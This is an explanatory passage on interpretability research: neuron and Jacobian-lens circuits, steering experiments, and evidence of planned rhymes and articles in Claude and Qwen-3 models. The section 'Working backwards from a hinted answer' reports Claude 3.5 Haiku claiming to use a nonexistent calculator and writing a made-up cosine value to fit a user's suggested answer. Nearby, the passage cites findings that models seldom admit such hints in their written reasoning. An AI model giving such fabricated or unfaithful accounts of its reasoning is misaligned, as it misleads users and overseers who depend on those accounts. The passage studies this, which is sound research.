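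Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the model's own neurons. Researchers had mostly avoided this because they believed such circuits would be too large to read. Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP layer, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. On a test of subject-verb agreement, around 200 neurons accounted almost perfectly for the Llama 3.1 8B base model's preference between forms such as "is" and "are".

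Their score for how much a neuron $v$ contributes on a prompt $x$ is its activation multiplied by a gradient:

$$\text{RelP}_v(x) = v(x)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The quantity $m$ is the sum of the scores of the model's five most likely next tokens. The researchers compute the gradient in a version of the model that holds the nonlinear parts constant, including the attention patterns. Like the attribution graphs, the method therefore can't explain why attention goes where it does. But it has no reconstruction errors, because the neurons are part of the model.

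The researchers applied this procedure to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These are the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude.

That match is less impressive than it sounds because Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons to fill them. Some labels are also imprecise. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

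The steering results are stronger evidence. The researchers multiplied the activity of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's supposed role. For example, when they suppressed "Texas", the model still named state capitals, but of other states.

They also tested one "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, on 50 such questions. In most cases, they could flip the top answer from the capital to the state by scaling this neuron alone between zero and twice its normal activity. In the Dallas example, that would mean answering "Texas" instead of "Austin". The unspoken middle step becomes the answer once the signal to name a capital is weak enough. This fits the arithmetic example, where the model had to override an intermediate result that it would otherwise have given as its answer.

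*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports further evidence that small sets of neurons have identifiable functions, in a larger open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

### Reading unspoken words with the Jacobian lens

One question about Dallas doesn't show how often models reason this way. Yang and colleagues (2024) and Biran and colleagues, in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), had already studied whether models answer two-step questions through an unspoken intermediate step. The latter paper's title refers to a possible reason for failures, which is that a network has a fixed number of layers and may not have enough left for the second step if it identifies the intermediate too late. Lindsey and colleagues summarize earlier work as evidence of genuine multi-step reasoning, "to varying degrees in different contexts".

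In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea more broadly on several Claude models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is simpler than an attribution graph. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later in the text.

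A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. Here the vectors are $h_{\ell,t}$, the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$, the residual stream after the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which the angle brackets denote:

$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \Big\rangle_{t' \geq t}$$

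On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular use of that concept in that text. Averaging is meant to keep only the general disposition. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last steps, where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final vector into a score for each token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

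The result is a ranked list of words. An older technique, the logit lens, is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. It works well in late layers but often gives unreadable results in earlier ones. The J-lens is readable in more layers, though its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Another variant, the tuned lens, is trained to match the model's final predictions, so it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate step.

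The same directions can be used for editing. To exchange one concept for another, take their directions $v_s$ and $v_t$ as the columns of a matrix $V$, and compute how much of each the hidden state $h$ contains:

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\,(\sigma(c) - c)$$

$V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the patched state contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays the same. Unlike steering with a large multiplier, this basic version only exchanges amounts already in the state.

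### How often the swap changes the answer

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every position, the top answer became "6".

The researchers repeated this swap on 50 two-step factual questions, replacing the true middle step with a randomly chosen one from the same category. A swap succeeded if the answer that fits the replacement became the most likely one. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

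This criterion is demanding because merely damaging the model would rarely make it give the right answer for a randomly chosen replacement. The failures are harder to interpret. The model may have taken a shortcut, the swap may have left other traces of the original concept in place, or the J-lens may represent some concepts poorly because it has directions only for single tokens.

A swap could also succeed even if the model doesn't use the middle step. The direction for "ant" might already contain a bit of "6", so the swap would insert the answer rather than the middle step. The same concern applies to the California features in the Dallas experiment. To check, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers at different depths of the network. If the intermediate swap worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Instead, the intermediate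 swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which suggests the model uses the middle step before it has computed the answer.

Another experiment tested whether the J-lens directions are special or just one of many ways to reach the same information. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that a few of these directions can describe. It is the set of vectors formed by adding a small number of J-lens directions, typically up to 25, with nonnegative weights. It usually accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activity.

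For each unspoken concept, they first built a probe direction without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply the concept in different ways and subtracted the average over all concepts. Then they split this direction into a part inside the J-space, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. They tried swaps with each part on 90 two-step questions:

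| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the probe inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

So most of what the probe detects has little effect on the answer unless it passes through the J-space. These figures quantify the earlier concern about probes.

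In longer chains, the intermediate results appear in the right order. Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42. All three numbers are absent from the lens in the first third of the network and then rise together. 21 ranks first in the lens about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about 8% of the depth later, and 49 only in the last layers. Activation patching confirmed that these are the depths at which the intermediate values matter for the answer. Each step uses some of the network's depth, which is the constraint behind the idea of hopping too late.

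The middle step can also be a decision. In one prompt, the model sees past choices between A and B, ending in A, and reads that the last outcome made it either happy or sad. It must then decide whether to repeat or switch, and reply with a single letter. The prompt mentions both strategies, but the lens mainly shows the one that fits the outcome. Swapping the strategy directions between the happy and sad versions of the prompt flipped the choice in both.

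### A planned rhyme in the lens

One example involves a planned word rather than an unspoken middle step. After the first line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light".

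The change in the last word is not very surprising, because a J-lens direction is constructed to make the model more likely to say a particular word, in this case "light", now or later. The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative. It looks like backward planning, because "morning" suits "light" and nothing in the definition of the "light" direction requires the model to change an earlier word.

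The swap doesn't show where the model makes the plan, though, because the researchers applied it at every position, including the one just before "morning". The representation at the start of the line might have had no effect on that word, since the model could have formed it again later in the line and used that instead. Testing this would require a swap at the start of the line alone. The result also comes from a single couplet, and the success rates for two-step questions don't indicate how often such a swap would work on rhymes.

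### Computations that bypass the J-space

The J-lens doesn't reveal everything a model uses. The researchers took questions that apply different operations to the same thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France, and swapped in another country each time. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

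Whether a representation affects the output also depends on the task. In one experiment, the model read passages in a language such as Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases, so even a J-lens readout can show information that plays no causal role in the task.

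A model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of the current line's length. Claude broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for the forties with those for the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had access to the length in both cases, but only the direct question brought it into the J-space. A planned word could be missing from the lens for the same reason, so an empty readout at the start of a line is weak evidence that the model is improvising.

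## Planned rhymes and hinted answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The J-lens experiment on "coming fight" couldn't show where the model had planned its rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues had already tested this on a different couplet in March 2025, by steering Claude 3.5 Haiku at one position at a time. They found only one position where steering changed the rhyme.

The main example is a couplet about a carrot. When the model always picks its most likely next token, it follows a first line ending in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

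### From the sound of "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers built an attribution graph for the last word of the couplet. An important part of the circuit was on the newline token, which marks the line break, so it was active before the model had written any of the second line. They expected that an improvising model would instead combine two groups of features at the end of the second line, one favouring words that rhyme with "grab it" and the other favouring words that fit the meaning.

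The main path has four steps:

1. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline token.
3. Six words later, at "starving", the candidate features contribute to a group of "say rabbit" features.
4. The "say rabbit" features raise the probability that the next token is "rabbit".

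Attention carries the information from the newline to "starving", though the graph doesn't explain why the later position reads from the newline.

The full graph is more complicated than these four steps. Other features promote the earlier sounds of possible endings, such as the "ab" that "grab" shares with both "rabbit" and "habit". One feature in the late layers is active just before "rabbit" and makes the model less likely to write it, while making the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like this one regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

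It isn't unusual for Claude 3.5 Haiku to keep information on a token that has little meaning of its own. For example, features for harmful requests often appear on the newlines after a user's harmful message. The "rabbit" and "habit" planning features are less typical in that they are active only on the newline, while many other features in these graphs are active on a run of neighbouring tokens.

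Lindsey and colleagues regard the two candidates as a sign of planning, because the model represents several alternatives instead of simply predicting its own output. That argument is weak by itself, since a system that predicted how the line would end, without using the prediction, might also represent two likely endings. The better evidence is that changing which candidate is active changes what the model writes.

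### Changing the candidates at the line break

The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model at the newline. In the first experiments, they left the second line unchanged up to "starving" and measured the probabilities for the last word. Since the words before the rhyme were the same with and without the intervention, they can't explain a change in the last word. This is relevant to the objection that a model might reach a rhyme by following correlations between words.

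**Suppressing the rhyme sound.** Perrigo reports in *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* that the model ended the sentence with "jaguar" when the researchers suppressed the feature for the rhyme. "Jaguar" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", but it makes sense after "like a starving". The intervention seems to have removed the requirement to rhyme but not the requirement to make sense.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features but left the rhyme features alone, the model switched to "habit", the other candidate in the graph. If the intervention had only damaged the model's activity, there would be no particular reason for it to choose a word the graph had already identified.

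The researchers took a planning feature for "green" from a different poem and activated it at the newline. The model then wrote a line ending in "green", which MIT Technology Review quoted as "freeing it from the garden's green". The line makes sense after a first line about grabbing a carrot, but it doesn't rhyme with it. "Green" also wasn't among the candidates in the original graph, so the injected feature is the only obvious reason for the model to write it.

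They also injected features for other rhyme sounds. Taken together, the experiments confirmed that the features at the newline strongly influence the last word.

Besides its role in planning, the "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts in ordinary text, including when the word is misspelled. The model apparently uses the same feature to represent a word it has read and a word it is going to write. If so, a researcher who finds such a feature active can't tell from its label alone whether it is part of a plan, and would also need to know where it is active and how later positions use it.

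### Steering at other positions

A "green" feature might push the model towards "green" wherever it is active, in which case injecting it at the newline would be weak evidence of planning. To check this, the researchers steered at each token separately, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and activating "green", and measured the probabilities for the last word.

The intervention had an effect only at the newline. If the "green" feature simply made the model more likely to output "green", the intervention should have worked at other positions too. This is probably the best reason to think the intervention changed a plan rather than adding a general preference for a word.

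The experiment doesn't show that the newline is the only position with information about the rhyme. Later positions can still attend to the first line, including "grab it", and might also represent the coming word through features that the experiment didn't change. The result applies only to the features the researchers changed, at the strengths they used.

*Where's the Plan?* uses the term "causally active planning site" only for places that pass an activation patching test. Lindsey and colleagues edited selected features instead. Their method shows more precisely which concept was changed, but unlike patching, it relies on the transcoder having found the right features.

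### How the planned word changes the rest of the line

The experiments described so far show forward planning. To find out whether the "rabbit" features also affect the words leading up to "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues built a second attribution graph, this one for the word "like".

The same "rabbit" features at the newline appear in this graph. They activate comparison features, which are normally active just before phrases such as "like a", and these promote "like". So the planned word already contributes to the model's choice of "like", which begins a phrase that can end with an animal.

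When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". Maar and colleagues quote the altered line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Both the original and the altered line begin with "His hunger was", which would suit either ending. They differ from the fourth word, where the line becomes either a comparison or a description.

The researchers also repeated their interventions at the newline and let the model rewrite the entire second line. They drew 500 samples for each intervention to estimate how often each final word appeared. The model restructured the line to lead to the new ending. With "green", for example, it dropped the sentence about hunger.

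For this couplet, the evidence seems to meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but Lindsey and colleagues mostly leave it to the reader to judge whether the words leading up to the planned word suit it. "Like a starving" fits "rabbit" but also fits "jaguar". The paper reports no measure of how much more likely the rewritten words make the new ending.

### The injection test on 25 poems

To test whether the effect extends beyond the carrot couplet, the researchers injected the planning features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

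Lindsey and colleagues don't state the number of trials behind this percentage. If they tested each word once on each poem, there were 50 trials and 35 successes. A rough 95% confidence interval is then

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{50}} \approx 0.70 \pm 0.13$$

or about 57% to 83%. This interval is arithmetic based on an assumed number of trials, not a figure from the study. It also treats the 50 trials as independent, which is optimistic because each poem appears twice. If the two trials on a poem always succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only 25, and the interval would widen to about 52% to 88%.

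Even the lower end would be a large effect, because a model writing a rhyming couplet would rarely end the second line with "rabbit" or "green" when neither word rhymes with the first. In the four poems that Lindsey and colleagues print as successes, none of the original second lines ends in either word.

Injecting a word can also change the rest of the line, not only its ending. One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and originally continues "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the second line becomes "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across the four poems, three of the "rabbit" lines introduce the animal with a "like a" comparison, the same construction that the graph for the carrot couplet linked to "rabbit". Three of the "green" lines pair the colour with another adjective, as in "wet and green".

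Some of the lines are strained, though. In a poem about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" and "rabbit" produces "who tried to be helpful and green" and "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". These are grammatical, but few writers would choose them. The success rate measures how often the model reaches the injected word, not how well the rest of the line prepares for it.

One of the "rabbit" examples ends in "a timid hare". Lindsey and colleagues present it as a success, so they may have counted close synonyms. If so, the rate for the exact word would be somewhat lower than 70%. The example also suggests that the planned target can be a concept instead of a particular word.

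### Working backwards from a hinted answer

The same study contains a second case, in arithmetic, where a later target affects what the model writes first. The user supplies the target, and the model writes an intermediate result that leads to it.

*Tracing Thought in Language Models* gives the full problem as floor(5 * cos(23423)). A person solving it step by step would find the cosine, multiply it by 5 and then apply the floor function, which rounds a number down to the nearest whole number. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't directly compute the cosine of such a large number.

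Without a hint, the model writes that it is using a calculator, which it doesn't have, and gives a value for the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation in the graph, but they can't rule out some computation their method misses, such as a guess based on the most common cosine values.

In the other version, the user says they worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model then writes 0.8 as the cosine, and multiplying this by 5 gives 4, the answer in the hint.

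The written steps alone can't show where the 0.8 came from. The cosine is about 0.755 (in radians), so multiplying by 5 gives about 3.78, and the correct answer is 3. Someone who calculated the cosine honestly but rounded it to 0.8 before multiplying would write the same intermediate value and reach the same wrong answer. (Lindsey and colleagues don't make this point; it follows from the arithmetic.)

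The attribution graph gives a different account. Features for "4" come from the user's hint. Features for "5" come from the problem and from the phrase "Multiplying this by 5", which the model had already written. Both sets, together with "divide by 5" features, activate a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues label "4 / 5 → 0.8", which promotes the digit 8. The model divides the suggested answer by 5 to find a cosine value that will produce that answer.

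To test this, the researchers inhibited each group of features, which reduced the activity of the features after it in the graph. Inhibiting "4 / 5 → 0.8" or "say 8" made the model less likely to begin its value with 8. Inhibiting "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved the response away from 0.8. These results show that the features affected the response, but inhibition alone can't show that a different target would have produced a matching intermediate value.

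When the researchers changed the hint, the model consistently wrote steps that ended at the newly suggested answer. An honest calculation that rounded early would still have given 0.8, so this experiment is stronger evidence against early rounding than the original response was.

The researchers ran the same check on a problem the model could solve, which required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model computing the square root of 64. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the model sometimes reconsidered its answer but always ended with the right one. In these two examples, the model worked backwards from the hint only when it couldn't do the calculation.

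Lindsey and colleagues describe both this case and the couplet as working backwards from a goal. Maar and colleagues similarly argue that when a model rationalises a suggested answer, it must already represent that answer before it writes the supporting steps. That seems right, but the user supplied the 4 in this case, whereas the model chose "rabbit" itself in the couplet. Nainani and colleagues would also exclude this case from their counts because 4 was already in the prompt, so the model might be attending to it rather than planning it.

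The interventions also differ. The researchers got a new line of the couplet by replacing an internal representation, but in the arithmetic problem they only inhibited representations, and changed the target only by editing the prompt. The equivalent test for arithmetic would be to leave the hint at 4, replace the "4" features with those for 3, and check whether the model writes 0.6 as the cosine.

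The graph also doesn't show why the model attends to the hint, though Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for sycophancy or for using hints might be involved.

Evidence from other models suggests that written reasoning often omits the influence of a suggested answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such an answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These figures suggest that the problem is fairly common, but because they measure only what the models wrote, they don't show that it always involves working backwards, as the graph indicates here.

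### Poems without planned-word features

The couplet was selected because it was a success, but selection alone is unlikely to explain why suppressing "rabbit" leads to "habit", why injecting "green" leads to "green", and why steering works only at the newline. These results are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned this rhyme. They are much weaker evidence about how often the model plans, or whether it does so in ordinary prose.

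The arithmetic case is a little weaker in this respect. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about the result before they analysed it, whereas for the couplet they had expected the opposite of what they found.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" gives no exact frequency, but it reports planned-word features in about half of the poems investigated. For the rest, it suggests that the transcoder may have failed to capture these features or that the model may not always plan.

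Both explanations are plausible. The transcoder might have no clear feature for a less common word. If that explains most of the missing cases, the model plans in considerably more than half of the poems. But many rhymes are easy enough to find at the end of a line, so a model could often manage without a plan. A third possibility is that the model sometimes plans only a rhyme sound and chooses the word later, which a search for planned words would miss.

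The injection test, run on a random sample of 25 poems, shows that the model can usually follow a planned word that researchers place at the newline. It does not show that the model would have put one there itself. The test's 70% result is higher than "about half", but the lower end of its confidence interval is close to one half, so the difference may be partly chance.

A better test, which doesn't depend on the transcoder, would take the poems without planned-word features and replace the whole hidden state at the newline with one from a poem that has a different rhyme. If the new rhyme appeared at the end of the line, the model probably had a plan that the transcoder missed. If nothing changed, improvisation would become more likely, although the model might still have a plan at another position.

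Outside researchers can't run this test because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. They can inspect the interactive attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues published, but they can't repeat the interventions or try other poems. Maar and colleagues criticize the evidence for resting on a small number of persuasive examples from one closed model. They also point out that a cross-layer transcoder takes days to train on a high-end GPU, even for a model of modest size. Their study therefore uses simpler steering methods on open models, where other researchers can check the results.

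## Circuits for planned words in open models of increasing size

The couplet experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't show how planning depends on a model's size. Hanna and Ameisen studied this in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They used public transcoders to trace circuits in the models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (0.6B to 14B). Each transcoder imitates a single MLP layer and has 163,840 features.

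### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

In three of the tasks, the model has to produce a function word that agrees with the word after it. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an", because the next word is "accountant". The earlier example, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", should lead to "is" before "1". A Spanish prompt describes a sea animal with eight tentacles and should lead to "el", the masculine article for "pulpo" (octopus). In each case the planned word is two tokens ahead, the shortest distance that Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning allows.

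The a/an set has 458 prompts, of which 105 need "an". The is/are set has 360 and the Spanish set 411. The measure is recall, meaning the share of prompts needing a given word on which the model's top prediction is that word. All five models did well on the more common "a" and "are", so the differences are in the rarer forms:

| Model size | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | zero: always "a" | very low |
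| 4B | between the small models and 8B | just below chance |
| 8B | higher than 4B, below 14B | perfect |
| 14B | above 0.8 | perfect |

The small models can do the subtraction, but they fail because the result doesn't affect their choice of verb. Every model gave the right number of animals when given the correct verb. The small models still gave the right number after the wrong verb, writing things like "there are 1 dog". The 14B model did much worse with the wrong verb because it tended to change the number to fit, for example writing "1" after "is" when several animals were left.

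The models did worse in Spanish, where recall of the feminine "la" rose with size but never exceeded 0.6. The circuits contained few features for the coming noun, and those few often stood for the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Changing these features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is not very capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

### From "accountant" to "an"

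In the 14B model's circuit for the financial-records prompt, the description activates features for accountants and accounting at the word "is". These activate features that promote "acc", the beginning of the planned word, and others that promote "an", which the model then writes. Other features probably promote both "a" and "an" where an article is due, so the planned word only has to favor "an" over "a". As in Haiku, the "accountant" features represent the word in any context.

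To test this on the whole dataset, the researchers needed a rule for finding such features automatically. A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most. They then changed the activations from $z$ to $z'$ and added the resulting difference to the MLP's output:

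$$\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}\,(z' - z)$$

The experiment set the planning features to zero on prompts that a model got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it got wrong. If the circuit is correct, zeroing the features should make the right article less likely, and multiplying them should make it more likely.

Both predictions held for "an". Zeroing lowered its probability, and multiplying raised it sharply, slightly more in larger models. Neither change had much effect on "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default, since a model would need information about the noun only to depart from it. The weak effect on "a" also limits the finding, because "a" is correct on more than three quarters of the prompts, and there is little sign that the planned word matters on those. The is/are results were similar, with effects only on "is".

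As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed an equal number of randomly chosen features active at the same token. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help. So the improvement depends on boosting particular features, not just on disturbing the model.

The multiplication also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often produce the wrong article. These models apparently already have the connection from "accountant" to "an" but don't always use it. They had far fewer active planning features on the "an" prompts they got wrong than on those they got right. The two smallest models seldom had any, and the 14B model had many whether it got the prompt right or wrong. Hanna and Ameisen call the circuits in the mid-sized models nascent.

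These counts depend on what each transcoder has learned, so differences in transcoder quality could explain part of the trend. The recall figures don't have this problem because they come from the models alone.

The interventions measured the probability of the article, not whether the model went on to write "accountant", so they are direct evidence for backward planning. The evidence for forward planning comes mainly from another experiment. When the researchers boosted planning features while the models continued children's stories, the models often wrote the planned word.

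### Whether "an accountant" is a stored phrase

One of two ways to explain these results without planning is that the vector for "accountant" happens to point partly in the direction of "an", so activating it automatically raises the score of "an". Combined with a general increase in the scores of both "a" and "an", this would be enough to produce the right article.

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while freezing all the other features, so the planning features could only affect the output directly. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect therefore passes through other features, such as those that promote "an".

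The other explanation is that the model has learned "an accountant" as a single unit, as it might store a long word that spans several tokens. Writing "an" would then involve no more planning than writing the first syllable of "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen answer with the is/are task. A model may well have stored "an accountant" as a unit, but it is much less likely to have stored "is 1 dog left". It also can't retrieve the number from a familiar phrase, because it has to subtract 4 from 5. The circuits still contain features for "1" that activate features promoting "is", and changing them has similar effects.

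This is a good reply to the strict version of the objection. A weaker version is still possible, in which the model has learned a link from "1" to "is" because "is 1" is common in text. The data are compatible with this, since number features were much more common for answers from 1 to 3 than for larger ones. But at a distance of two tokens, backward planning is more or less a learned link from a coming word to the word before it. Whether something so local should count as planning is still disputed.

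The story experiment also counts against the objection that "an accountant" is stored as a single phrase. Boosting the features for a planned word often made the models write it, but seldom with "a" or "an" in front, whereas boosting a stored phrase should produce the article and noun together. The result also shows that the features don't reliably lead a model to prepare for the noun in other contexts. The features that promote an article presumably need a sentence that already calls for one.

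A small experiment in Chinese suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to English grammar. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as English does in "four head of cattle", and the right one depends on the noun. Using ten sentences, the researchers suppressed the planned noun in one sentence and activated the planned noun from another. The smallest model switched to the new noun's measure word in 20% of cases, and the best-performing model did so in 52%. Blocking indirect effects roughly halved the success rate. Direct effects mattered more here than in English, possibly because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

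### Looking back for the rhyme

The couplets test whether models plan across a line of verse, which is much further ahead than two tokens. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, which reduces the chance that the models had memorised the second lines. Each model then wrote a second line, and they used a pronunciation dictionary to check whether the two lines rhymed.

The smallest models mostly failed to rhyme. After "Whispers of wind through the emerald trees," the 0.6B model wrote "The moonlight dances on the water's edge." The 4B model wrote a line that rhymed, "Singing the hush of a summer breeze." The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that only share a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

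The researchers traced circuits for up to 100 successful couplets per model. One begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed," and the 14B model continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit that emerges in the larger models works like this:

1. The last word of the first line activates features for its rhyme sound and features that mark the end of a line of poetry.
2. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
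3. As the line nears its end, "near end of line" features become active. They cause attention to go back to the end of the first line, where the end-of-line features attract it.
4. Attention brings the rhyme sound into the second line, where it stays active until the model writes a rhyming word.

Haiku represented candidate words at the line break, whereas the larger Qwen-3 models keep information about the rhyme sound at the token where it appeared and retrieve it when predicting the rhyming word.

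Attribution graphs don't explain where attention goes, so the third step required separate experiments. Boosting the "near end of line" features early in the second line made models above 0.6B rhyme more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing either these features or the end-of-line features at the end of the first line reduced rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets the models had originally rhymed every time. The lines remained fluent in both cases.

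When the researchers suppressed the "near end of line" features, they also identified the five attention heads whose attention to the first line weakened most. Redirecting only those heads to the start of the prompt reduced rhyming too, but by 20 to 30 percentage points less than suppressing the features did. These heads probably carry only part of the rhyme information.

### Whether the line prepares for its rhyme

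To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen tried to change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for that line's rhyme sound by −3 and activated the features from a randomly chosen couplet with a different rhyme sound at seven times their original values. The model then wrote a new second line.

In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the new lines had the new rhyme, and up to 60% matched its vowel. These figures are moderate, but the 14B model ordinarily rhymed correctly only 60% of the time. An early representation of the sound therefore affects a word several tokens later, so Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward.

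That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. A model that improvised its rhyme would also need to represent the sound at the end of the first line, and changing that representation would change its rhyme too. The features may only represent the word the model has just read. The result establishes that the sound at the end of the first line causes the later rhyme, but not that the model selected a word in advance.

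The steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the original sooner than randomly sampled lines did, but in the two smallest models they diverged no sooner. Earlier divergence does not by itself show backward planning, which requires the new words to suit the new rhyme.

So the researchers took the original and steered second lines, removed the last word from each, and had the model supply a new one:

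| Line given to the model | Steered towards new rhyme? | Rhyme measured | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | New | About the same for both lines |
| Steered | Yes | New | About the same for both lines |
| Original | No | Original | Near 100% |
| Steered | No | Original | Near 60% |

The model didn't produce the new rhyme more easily after the steered line than after the original line, as it should have if the steered line had set up that rhyme. Once the steering stopped, the model still usually produced the old rhyme after the steered line.

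The experiment included only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, which partly explains the near-100% figure. The drop to 60% therefore does not by itself show that the steered lines suit the old rhyme less well. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that there is no strong backward planning, though the results for the 8B and 14B models lean slightly toward it.

One reason for caution is that the test's target was a sound. Many words end in "-ayed", so half a line of verse can lead to one of them without any special preparation. The phrase "Like a starving" prepares for an animal, but it is hard to say what phrase would prepare for a sound. The test might therefore miss some planning for particular words.

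### Features that promote one particular word

A few of the 14B model's couplet circuits contain both rhyme-sound features and what Hanna and Ameisen call "say X" features, which promote one specific word and become active before the model writes it. In a couplet that ends in "in the night", for example, a "say night" feature is active before the model writes "night". These features often appear with endings that need a short lead-in.

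To test whether the features cause that lead-in, the researchers boosted them outside poetry, multiplying them by 3, 5 or 7 while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories. One story originally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With "say night" boosted, it became "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting "say dream" often produced phrases such as "recurring dream" or "American dream".

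The researchers counted a case as a full success if the continuation contained the target word, was coherent up to that word, and showed that the model had adapted the preceding words to suit it. Another language model, Claude Sonnet, judged coherence, and the researchers checked a sample by hand for coherence and adaptation. Larger models met all three conditions more often, but even the 14B model did so in only 10% of cases. Strong steering sometimes made a model write the target word where it didn't fit, or write only that word.

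The phrases in the successful cases are only a few words long, and most are common expressions. This makes the stored-phrase objection harder to dismiss here than in the is/are task, because a model could easily have stored "in the night" as a unit. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models plan by promoting short word sequences that end in the target, though they describe their uncertainty as "rather high". They regard this as an early stage of a mechanism that larger models might use more reliably.

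### Small models at the line break

Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Using their method, Nainani and colleagues concluded that the model improvised rather than planning ahead.

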